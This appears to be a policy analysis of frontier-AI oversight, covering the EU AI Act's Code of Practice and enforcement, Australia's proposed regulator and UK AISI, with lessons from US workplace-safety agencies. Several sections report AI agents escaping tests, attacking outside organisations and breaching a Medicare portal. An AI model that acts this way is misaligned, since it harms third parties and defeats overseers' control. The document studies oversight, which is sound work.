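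Companies would probably share less with CAISI if it could punish them, because their agreements are voluntary and their lawyers would be reckless to ignore the risk. Publishing critical findings seems less likely to deter them. UK AISI also relies on voluntary access and has no regulatory powers, yet it publishes critical findings about OpenAI's models and still receives the next one. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one large developer is not afraid of a stronger tester. A nuclear regulator doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, because a company that withholds information gets no licence. Congress could make CAISI less dependent on goodwill by giving it a legal right to test certain models before release, without letting it decide whether they may be sold.

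## The European Union: one office that shapes the criteria, tests and enforces

Unlike CAISI, the European Union already has the legal right to test frontier models. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, fine the developer and have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, which it founded in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The Office also organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, which most large developers follow to show that they comply with the Act. The same office therefore helps shape the criteria, runs tests, investigates failures and prepares penalties.

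### From the Act to the Code of Practice

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are so capable that the harm they cause could spread widely through the European market or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the EU rules with six American state bills, finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any current state law.

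Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties are legally binding but very general. For example, they give an auditor no numerical limit on how often a model may attack the wrong computer.

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, both computer scientists, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the groups responsible for the safety and security chapter. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them more direct access than most participants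 had.

The experts published the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged it adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

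### The limits that developers set for themselves

The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the developer must define "tiers". Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also include other quantities, such as how often the model tends to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

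The table follows the risk of cyberattacks from the Act down to a single model.

| Level | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | European Parliament and Council | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office ran | A duty to define measurable tiers, leave a margin and stop if the risk is unacceptable |
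| Safety framework | The developer | The tiers themselves, and the safeguards for each |
| Model report | The developer | Reasons why this model's risk is acceptable |
| Assessment | The AI Office | A judgement on whether the tiers, tests and reasons are good enough |

The Code is therefore mostly a process standard, and the outcome limits appear only in the developer's framework. Suppose two signatories measure how often their models attack outsiders without being told to, and one accepts a rate of up to 3% while the other accepts up to 10%. Both companies can write a justification for their limits. An auditor could check that each company had kept to its own limit, but could not use the Code to show that 10% was too high.

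The AI Office can still object. A signatory must send it the full framework within five business days of adopting it, and normally the model report by the time the model reaches the market. Officials who thought 10% too high could press the company to lower it, demand the evidence behind it, or test the model. If the company refused to lower the limit, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. That argument would depend on whether the limit was "appropriate", the word the Code uses for both the tiers and the safety margin.

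An obvious subject for such an argument is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which refers to "many" hardened systems without defining "many". If officials persuaded OpenAI to write "ten" instead, the criterion would be easier to audit. But competitors and the public might never learn the number, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where publication helps to reduce the risk.

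The Code can also acquire more force than its voluntary status suggests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. But CSIS notes that the text of the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. The Code explicitly requires them, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that search in time but find no qualified evaluator. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own testers suffice, but it will have trouble winning that argument if the Commission treats the Code as the measure of what Article 55 demands.

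### The slower route through harmonised standards

The Act provides for harmonised standards to eventually replace the Code. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, chiefly the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI. National delegations, which include many experts from industry, draft and vote on the text. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies its request, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

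No such standard has replaced the Code for frontier models. The joint committee has been working mainly on a 2023 request about high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It missed its original April 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties for many of these systems to December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. In December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described only two ways for developers of general-purpose models to prepare: sign the Code, or comply with its chapters by other means.

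A standard would improve on 20 private frameworks by applying the same test to every company. Outsiders could also read it, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards. But a committee of engineers and company delegates has no particular authority to decide how much risk society should accept.

The Commission could take over that decision, but it would first need to make a formal request for standards. If the standards bodies refuse the request, deliver late or produce something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, subject to a vote by a committee of the member states. Complying with these also gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission has therefore left limits to developers by choice as much as by necessity.

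### What the Commission can demand of a developer

The Commission's powers form a sequence, though it doesn't have to use every step. It can demand documents and information under *Article 91* of the Act. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under *Article 92*, itself or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

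Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can specify the connection speed so that a developer cannot obstruct a test by slowing the connection. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Unlike METR in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an expert working for the Commission would have legal backing for requesting access and would answer to the Commission.

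If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask for mitigation measures under Article 93. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a provisional finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

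The Commission can fine a developer for refusing one of these "requests", breaching its duties or supplying misleading information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the Act applies whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. The Commission must take account of any commitments the developer made under the Code when it sets the amount.

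However, legal powers over a foreign company have limits. The American export-control order against Anthropic barred non-US citizens from using its Mythos and Fable models. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it then took months for the EU to test Mythos, and an EU official conceded that the problem could happen again. A developer in Anthropic's position might have to disobey one government to obey the other.

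### How the Office has used its powers since August 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the Office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies explained how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these dialogues a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

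The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, as Mätzler reports.

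In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during separate tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both developers further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

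Her remark points to a weakness in a criterion that looks easy to audit. The Code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Anyone can compare the date of a report with the date the company learned of the breach, but a company that monitors its agents poorly learns of fewer breaches and so reports fewer. The Office needs its own way of finding incidents, or a separate criterion for how closely companies must monitor their agents.

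The Office may also lack jurisdiction over some of what happened. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected while models are being tested. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, disagreed, telling Agence France-Presse that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission's argument is reasonable, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. But the exemption is broad, and only the Court of Justice can settle which provision prevails.

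Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing unnamed sources. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly fined a developer of a general-purpose model or ordered one off the market. That is too short a time to call the enforcement weak, but the Commission has not yet publicly defended a limit against a developer that disagreed.

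Staffing will affect how much of this work the AI Office can do. The Office has about 125 employees, according to Agence France-Presse, and only about 40 work in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three civil society groups wrote to European leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

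### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act gives the Office outside advice through a scientific panel, which the Commission set up in June 2026. The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that at least 80% must come from the EU or closely associated countries, with no more than three from any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel.

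The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert". Under *Article 90* of the Act, it can send one to the Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that a model qualifies as one with systemic risk. The members must give reasons, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* shows that at least a simple majority must agree, which means 31 of the 60. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or ask for measures, but it does not have to do any of these. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

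So far the panel has mostly advised. It held a special meeting on loss of control in October and then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes these questions and the panel's plans but reports no qualified alert.

*Article 68* requires every member to be independent of AI companies. Their independence from the Commission is less certain, because the Commission selects them, decides whether to renew them and can hire them as evaluators. Some members also helped write the criteria. The European Commission's list includes Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, four of the 13 experts who led the drafting of the Code. They know well what the Code was supposed to achieve, but they would be judging their own work if they had to decide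 whether it had failed.

Independence from companies is not simple either. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel, and Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission must consider a person's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months before appointing them to evaluate a model. A developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise. Officials therefore weigh conflicts of interest case by case. That seems sensible while most people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them, but it makes the published declarations of interest important.

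### Procedural rights, the courts and Parliament

A developer facing a fine has the right to see and answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The implementing regulation gives it at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally inspect the Commission's file without redactions. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

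The developer can then go to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a decision and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But European judges usually intervene in complex technical assessments only if the Commission has made a manifest error. They would probably step in if an official had ignored half the test results, but probably not to replace a 3% limit with a 2% one. Court cases can also take far longer than the working life of a model. Intel's dispute over a competition fine that the Commission imposed in 2009 ended only in 2024.

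The public has less access to the courts than a developer does. If the Office accepts a lax limit, it may never issue a decision that anyone could challenge, and even if it does, outsiders usually have to show that the decision affects them directly and individually. Pressure for stricter limits has to come mainly from the European Parliament, which can question commissioners, amend the budget and the law, and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. It cannot order the AI Office to reject a company's framework. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, complained in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

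### The Meroni doctrine

Anyone who wants to move the criteria out of the Commission has to take account of the Court of Justice's 1958 ruling in Meroni. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, subsidised imported scrap metal with levies on the steelmakers that used it. It had two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the amount it had to pay, and the Court ruled in its favour.

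The Court objected that the private bodies exercised public power without the duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions and submitting to judicial review. It also held more generally that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy. Delegating such discretion would shift responsibility for the policy to a body that the treaties never gave it to.

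The Court has since been more permissive with public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban short selling (betting on a fall in prices). The legislation specified when and how the agency could act, and courts could review what it did.

For frontier AI, the doctrine affects some roles far more than others. An outside laboratory could run the 300 simulated attacks from the invented criterion, and a separate agency could check whether the upper confidence bound exceeded 3%. Neither task requires a policy choice. Telling a private body to decide, without guidance in law, what failure rate Europeans should tolerate would look much more like the scrap scheme. European medicines regulation divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Medicines Agency assesses a new drug and recommends a decision, but the Commission grants the authorisation.

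The Code does not directly conflict with Meroni because it is voluntary, a developer's limits bind nobody else, and the Commission can reject them. That defence depends on the Commission having the staff and the will to reject a limit. If it routinely accepted whatever developers proposed, developers would in practice make the choice that the Court wanted to reserve for public authorities.

### The case for combining the roles

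Few people can design a sound test of a frontier model, and the same knowledge helps in writing criteria, spotting bad audits and working out why a model escaped. If the EU split the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit equally among a criteria-setter, an evaluator and an investigator, each would have about 13. The three bodies would also have to compete for recruits with each other, not just with AI companies.

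A combined body can learn faster. Suppose the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic show that both companies followed their frameworks but took days to notice that their agents had reached the internet. The Office could ask other signatories within weeks how closely they monitor their agents, test one of those agents, and begin revising the Code. With separate bodies, the investigator would have to share its findings, persuade the criteria-setter that they mattered, and wait for a new text. The experts who wrote the Code took about ten months, while the standards committee had not finished its main task more than three years after the Commission's request.

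The strongest reason for combining the roles is accountability. When the American government reviewed GPT-5.6, developers and the public couldn't tell which agency had decided what, or by which criteria. In Europe, Virkkunen has to answer for the Code, the tests and the penalties, so she can't blame a lax limit on another agency. Developers also benefit because they deal with one authority instead of 27 national ones that read the law differently.

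### The case against

The same arrangement gives the Office a stake in the outcome of its own investigations. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, which the Commission had declared adequate. An investigation of the summer's incidents could conclude that the companies broke the Code, or that they followed it but it was inadequate. The second conclusion would embarrass the Commission, so officials would have a reason to prefer the first even if they acted in good faith. That bias would harm the companies, and it would also harm the public because a criterion that caused an accident would stay in force.

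Developers are also somewhat less candid with the Office because it can fine them, and anything they disclose in the compliance dialogues could later count against them. The Office can partly make up for this by compelling answers, but only when officials know what to ask. They didn't know to ask about the incidents they first read about in the press.

The Office is also exposed to pressure from the Commission's other aims. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine could disturb trade relations, which the Commission also manages. The Office promotes the industry too. In the autumn of 2026, according to the Commission's website, it was inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. Promoting the industry while regulating it is a milder form of the conflict that discredited the Atomic Energy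 Commission. American developers have reason to suspect that the Office will be harder on them than on Mistral, and everyone else has reason to fear that it will be too lenient with the whole industry.

Benifei proposes guaranteeing the Office "operational independence" and giving it more resources and technical staff. That would help it resist pressure from trade officials, but an independent Office would still be judging its own Code. The case for combining roles is strongest for testing and revising technical criteria, where expertise is scarce and errors are easy to correct, and weakest for investigating serious incidents. A separate investigator could establish what went wrong without making policy choices, so the Meroni doctrine would not be a major obstacle, and a handful of the Office's specialists might be enough to start one.

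## Australia and Britain: a technical institute with and without a regulator

Australia plans to split between two bodies the roles that the European Union gives to its AI Office. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator with the power to penalise frontier AI companies. A separate body, the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI), would supply the technical expertise. Britain has an older and much more experienced institute, UK AISI, but no regulator for frontier AI.

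### Australia's six duties

The announcement reversed a recent policy. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that ministers had shelved ten mandatory rules for AI, as business wanted. In July 2026 Albanese promised a set of Australian AI Standards, but he spoke mostly about the electricity and water that data centres use and about artists' control over work used in training. The November plan added the safety of frontier models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for companies:

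- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

These duties are about as general as those in the EU's AI Act. An auditor could already check whether a company had published a framework or turned evaluators away, but not whether it had managed a "serious risk", because the government has yet to define that term. It has also left open which companies count as frontier companies, how quickly they must report an incident and how large the penalties will be.

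Much depends on what the government means by independent evaluation. Officials said the Australian AISI would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's later and more intrusive proposal. The committee's final report, which has 46 recommendations, envisages evaluators embedded in the laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. A company that trains its models outside Australia could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Parliament accepts this idea, a test by UK AISI could help an American company comply with Australian law while having no legal effect in Britain.

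The Australian AISI would need the help. The government announced it only in November 2025. The institute had begun testing frontier systems by July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes the institute's first publication, an August study of AI agents that the industry department had commissioned from an outside research group. The committee wants the institute to have more money. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the law to specify what the people who test models and investigate incidents must be able to do. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

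### From a breached website to a proposed duty

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

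OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the Australian AISI learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

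The company therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

Several agencies, led by the prime minister's department, carried out a Rapid Review and made 18 recommendations. The government accepted all of them and published them on 10 November, but it withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents, and explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Their options for criminal law included penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance"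 and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

Of these proposals, only incident reporting appears among the six duties. The government accepted the others, but only by promising to "consider" or "explore" them, which commits it to very little.

The reviewers had also suggested a time limit for reporting, but the government promised only that companies would have to report "rapidly". To make this duty auditable, someone has to set the number of days and the event from which they are counted. Under the EU Code's five-day deadline, OpenAI would have reported at least 24 days late, but the weeks before it noticed the breach would not have counted. The parliamentary committee recommends active risk monitoring, which could shorten that earlier delay.

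The definition of an incident matters too. The agent tried to get past access controls at the health and welfare institute but failed and exposed no data, so a rule about successful breaches would not cover the attempt. A rule about misaligned behaviour might, depending on how it defined "misaligned".

The government caused some of the delay. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. His complaint about the address was fair, but the agency had set up that address to receive security tips and still took days to pass the news on. A better criterion would name one office that must receive reports, and the government would have to staff it at weekends.

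### Who would write the Australian AI Standards

The government has not announced who would write the detailed criteria or update them. In a July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) gave a new Office of AI in his own department the job of co-ordinating the design of the Standards. The Prime Minister of Australia's accompanying release, of the same title, also gave the office the job of speeding up their implementation. Parliament must pass the legislation. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the bills now being written will include the regulator.

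The Australian AISI's role in setting criteria is unclear. When ministers announced the institute, they expected it to advise them when laws needed to change, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. Under the November plan, it would provide technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve. That could mean drafting criteria for the regulator, commenting on someone else's draft or following what other countries do. So nobody yet has the job of setting specific limits, such as a failure rate of 2% rather than 3%.

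Albanese hinted at how updates might work when he said in his speech that he wants the government to deal with issues "in real time, without the bureaucracy having to contemplate every modification". Parliament could hardly amend a statute every time a new model made a test obsolete, so it will probably legislate general duties and leave the details to someone else. Australian ministers often make detailed rules through legislative instruments, many of which either house of Parliament can veto.

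The regulator could have this power instead. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, whose office the new regulator would follow, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* points out, is an existing example. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for dealing with harmful material online. If a draft is too weak, the commissioner can reject it and write a binding standard. She did this with two codes in 2023, and her standards took effect in December 2024. A frontier AI regulator with the same power could let developers propose a limit and still make the final decision itself.

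If the Office of AI kept control of the criteria, the body writing them would answer directly to the prime minister, who is also trying to attract frontier AI companies. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Australian AISI has a similar problem because it belongs to the industry department. A regulator could be more independent of these interests, but its independence would have little effect on the criteria if it only enforced what the Office of AI had written.

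### What becomes of a finding in Britain

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding paper assigned it to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out research and share information. The government wrote in the same paper that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

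UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No Act of Parliament establishes it, so a minister could redirect or close it without new legislation. Nor does any Act give it a right to test anyone's model.

UK AISI gives its findings to the developer, which may fix a flaw before release, and it publishes some of them. The findings also reach ministers, and DSIT (2026) said in a May 2026 announcement on AI security co-operation with Australia that the institute's research informs British policymaking. But no British authority has to act on a result. When the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, Britain had no frontier AI regulator for OpenAI to answer to.

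The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

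According to Mondaq, British policy that month still favoured practical tools and risk frameworks over prescriptive, AI-specific law. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, reviewed how financial firms were preparing for frontier models that can find flaws in software, and warned that the models were finding them faster than many firms could respond. The authority can press a bank to fix its software sooner, but it has no general power to decide how safe a model must be before OpenAI releases it.

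On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called instead for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator could deal with behaviour that belongs to no particular sector, such as Astra's attacks on outsiders. It could also stop authorities from each assuming that another was responsible.

AI affects human rights through face recognition, automated decisions about welfare payments and many other systems that are nowhere near the frontier. A regulator responsible for all of them might have little time left for models that can break out of a test. Australia's narrower regulator would avoid this problem but leave the other systems to existing agencies. Under either design, Britain would still have to decide whether UK AISI should become part of the regulator or remain a separate adviser to it.

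### Workplace safety in the United States since 1970

The US Congress chose a separate adviser when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which is part of the health department, studies workplace hazards and publishes its recommendations in "criteria documents". A typical one reviews the evidence on a substance, recommends a limit on workers' exposure, explains how to measure that exposure, and covers protective equipment and medical checks.

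NIOSH can't make any of this binding. That is the job of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, which also inspects workplaces and proposes fines. An employer that disputes a citation can take it to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal of three members appointed by the president for six-year terms. A commission judge hears the case first, the members may review the decision, and the losing side can then go to a federal appeals court.

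| | US workplace safety | Australia, as proposed | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who researches or tests | NIOSH | Australian AISI, perhaps with foreign institutes | UK AISI |
| Who recommends detailed criteria | NIOSH | Undecided | No body has this duty for frontier models |
| Who makes them binding | OSHA | Undecided | No regulator for frontier models |
| Who investigates incidents | Mainly OSHA | Undecided; several agencies reviewed the Medicare breach | No dedicated body |
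| Who enforces | OSHA | The new regulator | No regulator for frontier models |
| Who hears disputes | The review commission, then the courts | Undecided | No frontier rules to dispute |
| Who pays the researchers | Congress | The government | The government |

The commission prevents OSHA from being the final judge of its own citations, but its independence has limits. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the commission must accept any reasonable interpretation OSHA gives of an ambiguous rule, so a vague criterion still favours the agency that wrote it. The commission also cannot decide cases without a quorum, which it lost in April 2023 and lacked for more than two years.

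### Whether weakness brings better access

The argument that CAISI should have no enforcement powers because companies share more with a tester that can't punish them also applies to UK AISI. An institute and a developer can also agree within days on a test that no legislator had thought of, whereas a company compelled by law may hand over only what the law requires and contest any further requests.

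NIOSH's history gives this argument some support. In 1978 a union asked it to investigate a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. The company refused to hand over employees' medical records, and NIOSH had to go to court. A federal appeals court largely ruled in NIOSH's favour in October 1980, but a frontier model would be long out of date by the end of such a dispute.

But when access is voluntary, developers decide how much to give. Leading companies agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. Almost six months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed UK AISI anything close to pre-release access. The institute's access has improved greatly since, but a developer can still send a model late, limit the time for testing or refuse. Because the institute relies on developers for access, it also has a reason to word its criticism gently. It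 has criticised OpenAI's models in public, but outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish.

The Westinghouse case also shows that an institute can have a legal right of access and still be separate from the enforcer. Congress gave NIOSH the right to enter workplaces and question employers and workers, although it can't fine anyone. Parliament could give UK AISI a similar right to test models without making it a regulator.

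In Australia, the benefit of separating the institute from the regulator would depend on what information the institute shares with the regulator. In an October letter to Albanese, the parliamentary committee proposed that outside experts with access to company systems should have to report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. A developer would have good reason to treat these experts as inspectors, whichever organisation employed them.

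The committee's final report offers a partial solution called limited-use protection. Companies would have to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but regulators could not use that information to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies based on what they found. In the Medicare case, a regulator could not have based a fine on OpenAI's email, but it could have used the portal's own records of the attack.

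Some companies would escape punishment because nobody could prove the case without their report. That may be acceptable, since Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. The government did not mention limited-use protection among its six duties, although it accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore something similar.

### Forty-two years from recommendation to rule

Separating the researcher from the regulator can also cause long delays. Cutting stone or concrete releases fine silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. In its early years OSHA enforced limits equivalent to about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in general industry and about 250 in construction. NIOSH recommended 50 in a 1974 criteria document. That year OSHA announced that it was considering a new rule, but it did not formally propose one until 2013 or issue it until 2016. The new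 limit was the 50 micrograms that NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier. OSHA estimated that the rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year.

Most other substances have not had even this late revision. The 1970 Act let OSHA adopt existing standards in its first two years without the usual rule-making procedure. OSHA took most of its exposure limits from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. In 2014 OSHA said that 95% of its limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. That is around 450 chemicals, and OSHA's new limits for silica and beryllium since then barely change the total.

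OSHA tried to update its limits in 1989, tightening 212 and adding 164 for substances that had none. An appeals court struck down the whole set in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and that employers could feasibly meet the limit. The old limits came back into force. Australia could also start quickly by adopting foreign criteria, but its regulator would need a workable way to replace them.

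The division between NIOSH and OSHA explains part of the delay. NIOSH couldn't require OSHA to propose a rule, or even to explain why it hadn't. OSHA also couldn't copy NIOSH's number into a rule, because NIOSH could concentrate on health, while OSHA had to show that employers could afford the limit and had the technology to meet it.

A merged agency would have faced many of the same obstacles. It would still have had to prove a significant risk, as the Supreme Court required of OSHA in 1980. Employers would still have objected, and the White House could have held the silica proposal for two and a half years, as it did from 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average. That average excludes the time recommendations waited before OSHA began work on them.

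Congress tried to shorten the wait in a separate 1977 law for mines. When NIOSH sends the mine safety regulator a recommended rule with supporting criteria, the regulator has 60 days to propose the rule, refer it to an advisory committee or publish its reasons for doing neither. The deadline doesn't guarantee a quick result, and the regulator didn't adopt the 50-microgram silica limit until 2024. But the regulator can't ignore a new recommendation without explanation.

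Australia could put the same duty in its AI legislation, so that the regulator had to respond publicly whenever the Australian AISI recommended a criterion. Even 60 days is a long time for frontier AI, since OpenAI released Astra only about three months after METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, so the regulator would probably also need the power to issue temporary criteria. OSHA can issue emergency standards that last about six months, but only if workers face a "grave danger", and courts have blocked most of those that were challenged. Australian legislators would therefore have to define clearly what justifies a temporary criterion, and give it an expiry date so that a poor one did not stay in force for decades.

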